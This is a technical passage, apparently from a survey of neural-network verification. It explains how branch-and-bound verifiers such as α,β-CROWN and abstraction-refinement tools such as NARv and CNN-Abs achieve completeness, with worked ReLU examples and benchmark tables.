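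If the search reaches a leaf where every neuron is stable, each layer is affine on that leaf. Every neuron's input is therefore an affine function of x, and the split constraints are linear inequalities in x. The leaf is a polytope, possibly empty, and F is affine on it. Solving a linear program either gives the exact minimum of F on the leaf or shows that the leaf is empty. If the minimum is 0 or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If no leaf contains a counterexample, the property holds, because the leaves cover X. Henriksen and Lomuscio outline the same argument for VeriNet, with the total number of neurons in place of k.

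The intermediate cases need not be polytopes. When the verifier splits on a neuron in a later layer before fixing the states of earlier ones, the inputs that satisfy the constraint can form a non-convex region. This causes no problem, because the relaxation only has to contain every behaviour in the case.

The proof requires an activation function with finitely many linear pieces. The ReLU has two, so one split removes its error. A sigmoid is curved on every interval, so splitting its input range reduces the error but never removes it.

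The verifier must also enforce the split constraints when it computes bounds. The earlier property was that G(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − ½(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 is positive on the unit square. In the active case, G becomes ½(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. If the verifier minimises this over the whole square, it gets −0.4, the same bound that CROWN's area rule gave without a split. The inactive case also gives −0.4, and no neurons remain to split. With the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ in the active case and x₁ ≤ x₂ in the inactive case, both bounds rise to 0.1, which proves the property. A linear solver can take these constraints directly, while α,β-CROWN enforces them with multipliers.

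At each leaf, the verifier needs an exact answer, and it has to recognise empty cases, which contain no inputs. In the example with inputs x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, no x makes the first neuron active and the second inactive. If the verifier ignored this contradiction and minimised F, it could get a negative value that no input produces, and never settle the case. Empty cases also arise when the verifier's bounds are too loose to show that a neuron is stable, so it splits the neuron unnecessarily and one of the new cases is empty. Such neurons count towards k in the limit on the number of leaves.

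To guarantee a definite answer, the splitting rule must be able to reach every unstable neuron. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that Neurify skipped the convolutional layers when splitting a network with 4,804 ReLUs, so it was not complete for that network. At one disturbance size, Neurify gave no answer for 11 of 50 images, while VeriNet left 6 undecided.

A verifier that repeatedly halves the input region, instead of splitting on neurons, may never finish. Suppose F(x) = ReLU(x − ⅓) + ReLU(⅓ − x) = |x − ⅓| for x in [0, 1]. The property F > 0 fails only at x = ⅓. Repeated halving never produces an interval whose endpoint or midpoint is ⅓, so a search that tests only those points will continue forever. Splitting on the sign of x − ⅓ makes both neurons stable, and a linear program then finds the counterexample. If the minimum of F is not exactly 0, halving eventually settles the query, provided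 the bounds become exact as the intervals shrink and the verifier tests a point in each one. Bunel and colleagues' general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by less than a small ε. This prevents endless halving but can leave a query undecided if its minimum is that close to 0.

### When a stronger relaxation needs fewer cases

A verifier may not have to make every neuron stable if its relaxation is strong enough. Mao and colleagues study P₁, the tightest relaxation that works layer by layer. By their Proposition 5.3, if X is divided into convex polytopes that each remain a convex polytope after every layer, P₁ gives exact bounds on each part. The lowest of these bounds is then the true minimum over X.

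The proof follows one part, P₁, through the network. Suppose the verifier has the exact set of values for P₁ before some layer. It then computes the convex hull of the layer's input-output pairs, and the outputs in this hull form the convex hull of the real outputs. The set of real outputs is convex by assumption, so it equals its convex hull, and the verifier has the exact set after the layer too.

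Mao and colleagues call the condition necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary in the sense that, when the set stops being convex, some choice of later layers makes the bound inexact. The bound can still be exact for a particular network. For example, P₁ gives the correct minimum for the earlier network whose ReLU outputs form an L-shape, because everything after the ReLUs is linear.

The network for max(x₁, x₂) meets the condition without splitting. Its hidden layer maps the unit square to the pairs (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₂), which fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle is convex, so P₁ is exact even though one neuron is unstable.

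In Proposition 5.6, Mao and colleagues prove that a search with P₁ never needs more final cases than a search with a single-neuron relaxation, such as DeepPoly or the triangle, when each is counted under its own worst possible order of splits. The single-neuron search closes a case only when every neuron in it is stable, while the P₁ search closes a case as soon as the condition from Proposition 5.3 holds.

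The proof turns any search tree for P₁ into one for the single-neuron relaxation. The single-neuron search can make all the same splits, because P₁ splits only when a neuron is unstable, and the single-neuron search would not have stopped before that point. Where P₁ stops, the single-neuron search continues until every neuron is stable, so it ends with at least as many leaves.

Mao and colleagues show that the single-neuron search can need exponentially more cases than P₁. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs as a chain of two-input maxima, the single-neuron search needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while P₁ needs one.

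These numbers count the cases needed to make all bounds exact, but a practical verifier stops when it has decided the query. For two inputs, the single-neuron rule requires two cases for exact bounds, while the triangle proves without a split that the maximum stays below 1.6. P₁ is at least as tight on every case, so if both searches make the same splits when proving a true property, P₁ can discard every case that the weaker relaxation can. But the order of splits often depends on the bounds, so two verifiers rarely build the same tree. Mao and colleagues leave open how to make this approach practical, since computing P₁ and dividing a region into suitable polytopes may both be very slow.

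### Fewer cases or cheaper bounds

Better bounds reduce the number of cases but take longer to compute for each one. Bunel and colleagues measured both effects in their 2017 paper. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, their best method took an average of 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. On the full set of 188 properties, it solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. The times per case also reflect differences in software, since their method uses Python and a commercial linear solver, while the other two tools use C++ and a free one.

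Comparing one of Bunel and colleagues' variants with Planet shows the effect of the bounds more clearly. Both split on ReLUs and use triangles, but the variant recomputes every l and u after each split. It did much better than Planet on ACAS Xu, but was much slower than the other methods on a set of easier queries about a shallow network. In their later paper, Bunel and colleagues report that recomputing the bounds for only some layers is sometimes enough.

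Choosing better splits also reduces the number of cases. The 2017 tests used a quick estimate of how much each possible split would improve the bound. Choosing splits this way produced about a tenth as many cases as always halving the longest side of the input region. The later paper extends this idea to choosing which ReLUs to split.

Results so far favour sparing use of relaxations that need a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues cite work by Ferrari and colleagues, who combined multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound and got the best overall performance by applying the relaxations before branching. Constraints that hold on the whole region also hold in every case inside it, so the verifier needs to compute them only once.

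## How α,β-CROWN turns bound propagation into a complete method

α,β-CROWN runs a branch-and-bound search, but it usually bounds each case with bound propagation instead of a linear solver. Each split replaces a neuron's relaxation with one exact line, y = z or y = 0, so once the search has split every unstable neuron, the verifier no longer approximates any activation function.

Geng and colleagues seem to have had this precision in mind. But the bounds can still be too loose to decide the query, because CROWN computes them without the split constraints.

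### Exact lines are not enough

Consider a network with four inputs, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, each between 0 and 1. It has three ReLUs, whose inputs are

a = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, b = x₂ − x₁ − 0.1 and d = y₁ − y₂,

and its output is

F = 1.1 + ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − y₂ − ReLU(d).

Since y₂ + ReLU(d) is the larger of y₁ and y₂, it is at most 1. The other two ReLUs are never negative, so the minimum of F is 0.1 and the property F > 0 holds. All three neurons are unstable. The triangle relaxation's best lower bound on F is −0.4, because its upper line for ReLU(d) is 0.5 too high at y₁ = y₂ = 1.

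Suppose the verifier splits on a, then b, then d. The table gives the cases with d ≥ 0. For d ≤ 0, y₂ replaces y₁ in each formula, and the bounds are the same.

| Case | F after substituting the exact lines | Minimum over all of X | True minimum in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 1.1 − y₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | 1 + x₁ − x₂ − y₁ | −1 | 0.1 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ − y₁ | −1 | 0.1 |
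| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 0.9 − y₁ | −0.1 | None, as the case is empty |

CROWN minimises each formula over the whole region X, so it proves the property only in the first case. In the second case, the minimum is at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where a is −1.1, but that case requires a to be at least 0.

The last case, where a and b are both at least 0, is impossible because a + b equals −0.2 for every input. The substitution still replaces ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) with −0.2, although the sum of two ReLUs can never be negative, and the bound comes out at −0.1. The verifier has no neurons left to split, so it cannot improve this bound by splitting further.

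Splitting on d first would have avoided the problem. F then becomes 1.1 + ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − y₁ in one case and 1.1 + ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − y₂ in the other. Using 0 as the lower line for the two remaining ReLUs gives a bound of 0.1 in both cases, so the search ends there. But a complete verifier must reach an answer whichever order its splitting rule chooses.

### Falling back on linear programming

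Xu and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.1 that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds alone is incomplete. Their counterexample is the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], where the property to verify is that the output is at least 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. When both neurons are active or both are inactive, the output is exactly 0. In the two contradictory cases, where only one is active, bound propagation computes x − 0 or 0 − x, and either can be as low as −1. The overall bound is therefore −1, so the verifier can't prove the property even though it is true.

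They noted that earlier work had usually assumed that a verifier was complete if it combined a sound bounding method with a search that could cover every case. Completeness also requires the bounding method to detect when splits contradict each other, as a linear solver does.

Xu and colleagues' remedy was to use bound propagation for most of the search and call a linear solver only when progress stops. In their experiments, they called the solver when the list of open cases reached 12,000, a limit they set because of the graphics processor's memory. If the linear program proves a case or shows that it is empty, the verifier tries to prove the larger case that contained it, since a proof there removes all the smaller cases at once. Xu and colleagues also call for the linear solver whenever every unstable neuron has been split. Their counterexample needs this second rule because it never has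 more than four cases and so never reaches the limit.

Theorem 3.2 in the same paper states that the search becomes complete if linear programming detects every empty leaf. This condition is too weak. The proof assumes that bound propagation gives the exact minimum on every leaf that contains inputs, but the cases in the second and third rows of the table contain inputs, and CROWN's bound there is still −1 instead of 0.1. The algorithm doesn't have this gap, because it uses the linear program to compute a new bound for each difficult case, with the split constraints included, as well as to check whether the case is empty.

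Bound propagation is fast, but its speed alone did not make verification faster than linear programming. On the easiest group of queries, a verifier based on linear programming took 522 seconds on average. Bounding many cases at once on a graphics processor, with untuned slopes, took 587 seconds because the bounds were so loose. Tuning the slopes but handling one case at a time took 94 seconds, and combining tuned slopes with parallel bounding took 12 seconds.

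### Adding the split constraints to the bound

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for a linear solver by building the split constraints into bound propagation. Take a case that requires z ≥ 0, where z is a neuron's input, and choose any number β that is at least 0. Throughout the case, βz is at least 0, so F − βz is never greater than F. Minimising over all of X instead of just the case can only lower the result, so

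minimum of F over the case ≥ minimum of (F − βz) over X.

The right-hand side no longer contains the split constraint, so bound propagation can handle it. For a case that requires z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead of subtracting it. Each split neuron has its own β, called a Lagrange multiplier. A positive multiplier penalises inputs that violate the neuron's split constraint but doesn't exclude them.

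In the example, the impossible case has one multiplier for a and another for b. Subtracting both terms from 0.9 − y₁ gives

0.9 − y₁ + 0.1(βₐ + β_b) − (βₐ − β_b)(x₁ − x₂),

and the minimum of this over X is

−0.1 + 0.1(βₐ + β_b) − |βₐ − β_b|.

If the two multipliers are equal, the last term disappears and the bound is −0.1 + 0.2β. It is positive for any β above 0.5, reaches 0.1 at β = 1, and grows without limit as β increases. Unequal multipliers also give a valid bound, but it may be poor. For example, βₐ = 1 and β_b = 0 give −1, which is worse than the −0.1 from setting both to zero.

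The unlimited growth shows that the case is empty. F never exceeds 2 on X, so the lower bound couldn't exceed 2 if the case contained even one input. It does exceed 2 when β is above 10.5. The verifier doesn't have to raise β that far, because it can discard any case whose lower bound is above 0.

Multipliers also tighten the bounds in the cases that do contain inputs. In the second row of the table, setting β = 1 for a turns 1.1 + a − y₁ into 1.1 − y₁, so the bound rises from −1 to the true minimum of 0.1. The third row works the same way with b.

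The change to CROWN is one extra step in the backward pass. After the verifier replaces a split ReLU with its line, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the neuron is active and adds β if it is inactive. It then continues to the previous layer. A pass with fixed multipliers takes about as long as one without them, and setting every β to 0 gives the CROWN bound.

### Optimising α and β together

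While some neurons are still unstable, the bound depends on both the slopes α of their lower lines and the multipliers β of the neurons that the search has split. Wang and colleagues optimise the two together by gradient ascent, keeping each α between 0 and 1 and each β non-negative. As with α-CROWN, the verifier can stop after any number of steps. A graphics processor can run this optimisation for many cases at once, and Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 in their experiments.

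Wang and colleagues' method can also optimise the bounds l and u, using separate slopes and multipliers for each neuron, but the number of variables then grows as L²d² for a network with L layers of d neurons. Sharing the variables among neurons in the same layer reduces this to L²d.

Recomputing every neuron's bounds l and u for each case took too long on the networks tested. The verifier therefore computed them once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only the bounds of neurons that the search had split. This made the bounds looser but let the verifier examine many more cases, which was faster overall for most networks.

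This shortcut is one reason impossible cases come up. In the example, once a is at least 0, b = −0.2 − a is at most −0.2, so the second neuron must be inactive. A verifier that recomputed the bounds on b with the split constraint would detect this and never create the impossible case. One that kept the original range, −1.1 to 0.9, would still treat the neuron as unstable.

### Why the multipliers are enough

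The completeness proof relies on linear-programming duality. If a linear program's constraints can be satisfied, the best bound from its dual problem equals the program's minimum. If they can't, and the dual has at least one feasible solution, the dual's value has no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues show that α and β correspond to variables in the dual of the triangle linear program with split constraints. Their Corollary 3.2.1 states that, for fixed l and u, the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as that linear program. In the impossible case of the example, giving a and b equal multipliers amounts to summing the constraints a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, which yields −0.2 ≥ 0, a contradiction that the verifier can scale up by an arbitrarily large factor.

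Theorem 3.3 then states that β-CROWN with branch and bound on ReLUs is sound and complete. It is sound because every bound in the search is sound for any allowed α and β. In any search that splits ReLUs, a linear program is exact on every fully split case, so to prove completeness Wang and colleagues only have to show that β-CROWN can match the linear program on those cases.

Once no unstable neurons are left, the bound depends only on β, not on α or any l and u. It is concave in β, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to its highest value. By the corollary, that value equals the linear program's minimum. If the case is empty, the bound grows until the verifier can discard the case.

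To see why the bound is concave, take a box with centre x₀ in which every input can move by up to ε. After the backward pass, the remaining function has the form (c + Pβ)·x + q·β + r, where c, P, q and r depend only on the network and the splits. Its minimum over the box is

c·x₀ + r + (Pᵀx₀ + q)·β − ε‖c + Pβ‖₁,

where the last term adds up the absolute values of the input coefficients. Everything before that term is linear in β, and subtracting a sum of absolute values keeps the function concave.

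Splitting makes the activation functions exact, but completeness also requires the verifier to enforce the conditions under which each exact line applies. α,β-CROWN can do this with multipliers because the problem that remains in a fully split case is a linear program. This basis for completeness differs slightly from the one Geng and colleagues give.

### What a finite number of steps can guarantee

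The theorem assumes that the optimisation of β converges, but an actual program stops after finitely many steps. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient ascent that adapts the size of each step. The learning rate, which scales the steps, started at 0.05 for β and shrank by 2% after every step.

These settings can leave even the small example unsolved. In the second row of the table, the bound is −1 + 1.1β for β up to 1, where β is the multiplier for a, so the bound becomes positive once β passes 0.91. Because the gradient is constant, each Adam step is about as long as the learning rate. Starting from 0, 20 steps raise β to about 0.83, which gives a bound of −0.09. The verifier therefore still has no proof, even though the property is true and every neuron is split. Three more steps would be enough, as would starting from a multiplier that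 the verifier had already raised in a larger case.

Extra steps don't always help, though, because with this schedule they add up to at most 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, however many the verifier takes. If the output used 10·ReLU(a) instead of ReLU(a), the minimum of F would still be 0.1, but β would have to exceed 9.9.

The proof avoids this problem with a line search, which tries different step lengths instead of following a preset schedule. Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix that, without full convergence, the verifier may fail to recognise an empty case. This doesn't affect soundness, since at worst the bound is too low. To keep the method complete, they propose using the line search once every unstable neuron has been split. They add that the verifier rarely reaches that point, because it usually finishes or runs out of time first.

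The main algorithm also has two stopping rules that the theorem leaves out, and either can end the search without an answer. The algorithm stops if its lower and upper bounds on the minimum differ by less than a chosen tolerance, or if the number of open cases reaches a memory limit.

When a property is false, the verifier also has to find an input that violates it. Wang and colleagues run the network on the input that minimises the final linear function, but this input may not violate the property. They note that the lower and upper bounds meet when the problem is solved exactly.

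Suppose the constant in F is 0.9 instead of 1.1, so that the true minimum is −0.1. In the second row, β = 1 gives the correct bound of −0.1, but the function left to minimise, 0.9 − y₁, no longer depends on x₁ or x₂. The verifier might pick x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where F is 0.8. A linear solver would return an input that satisfies the split constraints and violates the property. An attack would probably find a violation here too.

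### Modes that are not complete

α,β-CROWN includes several methods, and not all of them are complete. MathWorks, which provides a MATLAB interface to the verifier, documents α-CROWN as incomplete and β-CROWN as complete only for networks whose activation functions are all piecewise linear and which have no other source of non-linearity. Wang and colleagues give the same limit. They add that branch and bound still works with other activation functions, but completeness is difficult to guarantee.

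The tool can also split the input region instead of the neurons, a version Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial for control engineers. If the bound on a box is inconclusive, the verifier divides the box into smaller ones and bounds each of those. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. This version needs no multipliers because every case is a box, and CROWN can minimise a linear function exactly over a box. According to LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates*, the code marks a box as verified only when at least one of its lower bounds is strictly above the corresponding threshold.

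Like repeated halving, input splitting may therefore never finish if the minimum of F is exactly 0. Li and colleagues list "unknown" as a possible result alongside "verified" and "falsified".

A user can also choose to stop β-CROWN early. The lowest bound among the cases so far is still sound, and it usually improves as the search continues. Wang and colleagues compared this early-stopped version with PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that relaxes groups of neurons together. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, PRIMA proved 59.8% of images robust and β-CROWN proved 72.7%, while an attack showed that at most 73.2% could be robust. On a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved 42.8% and β-CROWN proved 62.0%. The attack's limit there was 82.0%, so β-CROWN left 20% of the images undecided.

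### More cases, each examined quickly

Wang and colleagues tested the complete version on three image classifiers with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. They ran 100 queries on each classifier, with a limit of one hour per query. The table gives the average time per query and the share of queries that ran out of time. The first three rows use essentially the same splitting rule, and the last uses a better one.

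| Method | How it bounds a case | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear program | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | Bound propagation with multipliers | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, better splits | Bound propagation with multipliers | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 6 s, 0% |

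The developers of the first two methods reported their figures from different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable, and the number of cases is more informative. On the base network, the linear-programming method examined about 1,000 cases per query, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 510,000 in a tenth of the time. On the deep network, adding the multipliers reduced the average from 2,455 cases to 205.

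Within each case, β-CROWN with fixed l and u still can't give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Its advantage is that it can split many times.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Later additions to α,β-CROWN reduce the number of cases further. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour. Mixed-integer solvers have long used cuts, but bound propagation had no general way to include them until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and uses them to tighten the bound on each case.

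In the four-input example, y₂ + ReLU(d) ≤ 1 is a valid cut, since the left side is the larger of y₁ and y₂. Under the triangle relaxation, the left side can reach 1.5. A verifier can treat the cut like a split constraint and add γ(y₂ + ReLU(d) − 1) to F, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, the terms containing y₂ and ReLU(d) cancel, leaving 0.1 + ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). The bound is then 0.1, so the verifier doesn't have to split.

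*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from relationships between neurons in cases that the verifier has already proved during the search. For example, once the verifier has proved the case with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, any remaining violation must have at least one of these two neurons inactive. If s is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes the linear constraint sₐ + s_b ≤ 1, which can help in other parts of the search. NeuralSAT also records infeasible combinations, but uses them to skip cases instead of tightening bounds. BICCOS solved benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods were too slow for.

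*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the problem in two ways. The first is to remove parts of the input region that the verifier has already proved or that are irrelevant to the current case. In the example, the first backward pass gives

F ≥ 0.6 − ½y₁ − ½y₂,

which is positive whenever y₁ + y₂ is below 1.2. Any violation must therefore have y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.2, and since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.2. On this smaller box, d ranges only from −0.8 to 0.8, and the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.3. Four more rounds of the same reasoning would raise it to 0.1 and prove the property without a split.

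The second way is to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons directly. In the case with a ≥ 0, this could lower the upper bound on b from 0.9 to −0.2, so the verifier would never create the impossible case. The method does all this on a graphics processor without an external solver. *Clip-and-Verify* reports tighter bounds on several benchmarks and far fewer cases on some.

The completeness theorem already holds for β-CROWN without any of the three. It still holds with them, as long as every cut is valid and clipping removes only inputs that can't violate the property. They could let a program with a limited number of gradient steps return an answer instead of "unknown", because they can settle a case before the search reaches a leaf where the multipliers fail to converge.

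### Completeness claims for other tools

MN-BaB, a verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound, and its claim to completeness rests on the same kind of search. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that MN-BaB splits ReLUs because splitting the input region is inefficient when the network has many inputs. The multi-neuron constraints can reduce the number of cases, but completeness depends on the splits and on exact bounds for the final cases. As described, the search stops only when the lower bounds are above 0 or when it finds an input with a value below 0, so a minimum of exactly 0 meets neither condition.

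PyRAT and CORA, which Ladner and colleagues list in third and sixth place in the 2026 competition, work with sets such as zonotopes. Whether such a verifier is complete depends on how it handles splits. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but a split constraint can break that symmetry. For example, cutting the unit square along x₁ = x₂ leaves two triangles, neither of which is a zonotope.

A tool that encloses each triangle in a new zonotope loses part of the constraint, just as CROWN does without multipliers. It can avoid this by storing the constraint as an inequality alongside the zonotope, which together form a star set, or by using a linear program or multipliers when it computes the bound. If it splits only the input box, every case remains a box and this loss doesn't occur, but the search has the same weakness as input splitting in α,β-CROWN.

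## Abstracting the network itself and refining it back

The verifiers described so far relax the activation functions but keep every neuron. Other "abstraction-based" tools instead shrink the network by merging or removing neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) calls this structural abstraction, and calls the relaxing of activation functions dataflow abstraction. A verifier can undo the shrinking step by step until it recovers the original network, so structural abstraction can become as precise as the original.

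Upper bounds are more convenient here than lower ones. Let N be a network with a single output, and let the query be whether N(x) stays below c for every x in X. This is the standard form with F(x) = c − N(x). A network M over-approximates N if M(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in X. If M stays below c on X, then so does N, but if M reaches c somewhere in X, N may still stay below c, so the query is undecided.

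### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which comes from the verification of hardware and software, uses such a network as follows.

1. Merge or remove neurons of N to get a smaller network M that over-approximates it.
2. Run an ordinary verifier on M. If the property holds for M, return "holds".
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample x that the verifier found for M, and run N on it. If N(x) ≥ c, return "violated".
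4. If N(x) < c, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only because M is imprecise. Restore some of the neurons and go back to step 2.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, built a loop of this kind around the verifier Marabou. Their main difficulty was step 1, because merging two neurons can raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others.

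### Merging neurons so that the output can only grow

Controlling the direction of the error requires knowing whether increasing a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections, so Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz first copy them. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights 2 and −3 becomes two neurons with the same inputs, one keeping the 2 and the other the −3. They then work backwards from the output, copying neurons again so that each copy leads only to neurons that raise the output when they increase, or only to neurons that lower it.

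The new network computes the same function as the original, but each hidden neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign. Each hidden neuron is labeled "inc" if increasing its value raises the output, or "dec" if decreasing its value raises the output. Copying neurons can multiply their number by up to four, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become as many as 1,200 before any are merged.

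The method can then merge two neurons in the same layer and class. For inc neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two old incoming weights, and each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old outgoing weights. The merged neuron's value is at least as large as either old value, so the output cannot decrease. For dec neurons, the method takes the smaller incoming weights instead. If it merges as much as possible, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer.

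Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and output

N = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

(The incoming weights are from Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, with every outgoing weight simplified to 1.) Its maximum is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, at the input (1, 0). All three neurons are inc. Merging the first two gives incoming weights of max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. Merging the third as well gives

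M = 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),

which has a maximum of 12.

Suppose the query is whether N stays below 10. The verifier finds that M reaches 12 at (1, 0), but N is only 7 there, so the counterexample is spurious. To choose which neuron to restore, the method looks for a large difference between an original neuron and the merged one. It multiplies the difference in their values on the counterexample by the difference in an incoming weight. At (1, 0) the merged neuron's value is 4 and the original values are 1, 4 and 2, so the best scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4. The method restores the first neuron, which gives

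M = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

The maximum of this network is 9, so the property holds, and the loop proved it with two neurons instead of three. A query about 8 would need one more refinement, which would restore N. For a query about 6, the first counterexample would be genuine.

The merge rule requires the inputs to the merged neurons to be non-negative, since a larger weight gives a smaller product when the input is negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the network's own inputs can be. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz state their lemma for every input, but it can fail when neurons in the first hidden layer are merged. For example, the rule merges ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) into 2·ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, where the true value is 1. Shifting the inputs so that each range starts at 0, and adjusting the biases to match, avoids the problem.

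### Freezing neurons and cutting connections

Merging neurons with very different weights can be very imprecise. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds a second operation, freezing, in the tool NARv. Freezing fixes an inc neuron at its upper bound, or a dec neuron at its lower bound, and adds the resulting constant to the biases of the next layer. In one example, merging two neurons raises the output on a particular input from 5 to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv also drops the separate classes for positive and negative outgoing weights, so preparing a network at most doubles its size.

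In the three-neuron example, freezing the first and third neurons at 1 and 2 leaves 3 + ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), whose maximum is 7. Freezing discards the relation between a neuron and its input, as an interval does, but 7 is still the exact maximum of the original network because all three neurons are largest at the same input.

Liu, Xing and colleagues show that the order of merges can matter when they are in adjacent layers, although Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz write that the merged network depends only on which neurons are grouped together. In an example from Liu, Xing and colleagues, a small network computes 7x for non-negative x, and the same two merges turn it into 10x or 8x depending on which comes first. Undoing merges in an arbitrary order may therefore produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv records which steps depend on which, and reverses a step only when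 no remaining step depends on it. Rebuilding M from the original network after every refinement would also be sound, since each merge only raises the output.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which uses shrunken networks to prove explanations of a classifier's decisions, has a similar restriction. A refined network may merge only neurons that the previous network had already merged. Otherwise the refined network could have more neurons and still be looser than the previous one for some inputs.

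*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that removes connections instead of merging neurons. It works on convolutional networks, where a neuron often depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. CNN-Abs computes bounds for a set of neurons, cuts their incoming connections and treats the neurons as extra inputs that can take any value within those bounds. It can then remove earlier neurons that no longer lead to the output. Refinement restores some of the connections, along with any removed neurons they reach.

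Cutting neurons over-approximates the network because the cut neurons can still take every value they take in the original network, but it loses the relations between them. In one small example, a network that always outputs 0 can output 2 after the cut. The method suits convolutional layers because cutting a few neurons can also disconnect the many earlier neurons that feed only into them. In a fully connected layer, the remaining neurons usually still depend on all the earlier ones.

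Some ways of shrinking a network do not directly give an over-approximation. *DeepAbstract* (2020), for example, clusters neurons that behave similarly on a sample of inputs. Those neurons may behave differently elsewhere in the region, so the method needs a further step to transfer a result back to the original network.

### Where the completeness comes from

By Lemma 2 in the CNN-Abs paper, the loop is sound and complete if the verifier in step 2 is sound and complete and finitely many refinements restore the original network. Ostrovsky and colleagues omit the proof, which is short. Every call to the verifier ends, and each round either returns an answer or restores part of N. If no earlier round returns an answer, M therefore equals N after finitely many rounds. A counterexample for N cannot be spurious, so the loop then returns an answer.

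The first condition matters more, because the second is easy to satisfy. A network has finitely many neurons and connections, so a loop that restores at least one each round and never removes any again must eventually finish.

For example, suppose the loop uses CROWN without splitting as its verifier and refines whenever CROWN returns "unknown". The network computes max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂, and the property to verify is that the output stays below 1.2. Merging the two neurons gives 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 4. One refinement restores the original network, for which CROWN's upper bound is 1.5. The loop still cannot decide the property, even though the property is true and the abstraction is now exact. With a verifier that splits, the loop would return "holds" in the last round.

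The loop's completeness therefore depends on the verifier inside it. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz note that their method may become incomplete if the underlying solver is incomplete. Liu, Xing and colleagues likewise call NARv complete because the two verifiers it uses, Marabou and Planet, are complete.

Splitting ReLUs eventually leaves only linear programs to solve, whereas restoring neurons usually makes the next query harder. The last possible query is the original problem, with all its unstable neurons. The abstraction is then as precise as the original, which meets Geng and colleagues' condition but doesn't decide the query.

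### Experiments with earlier verifiers

The main measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and use Marabou or Planet. The table compares how many queries each verifier solved alone and inside a refinement loop. The NARv rows add up the results for four perturbation sizes.

| Source | Queries | Verifier | Time limit | Solved alone | Solved with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz | 90, two properties of the ACAS Xu networks | Marabou | 20 hours | 35 | 58 |
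| Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz | 900, robustness of the ACAS Xu networks | Marabou | 20 hours | 893 | 805 |
| Liu, Xing and colleagues | 100, handwritten digits | Marabou | 10 hours | 69 | 95 |
| Liu, Xing and colleagues | 100, handwritten digits | Planet | 10 hours | 100 | 100 |
| Liu, Xing and colleagues | 48, small colour photographs | Marabou | 10 hours | 16 | 34 |
| Liu, Xing and colleagues | 48, small colour photographs | Planet | 10 hours | 1 | 21 |

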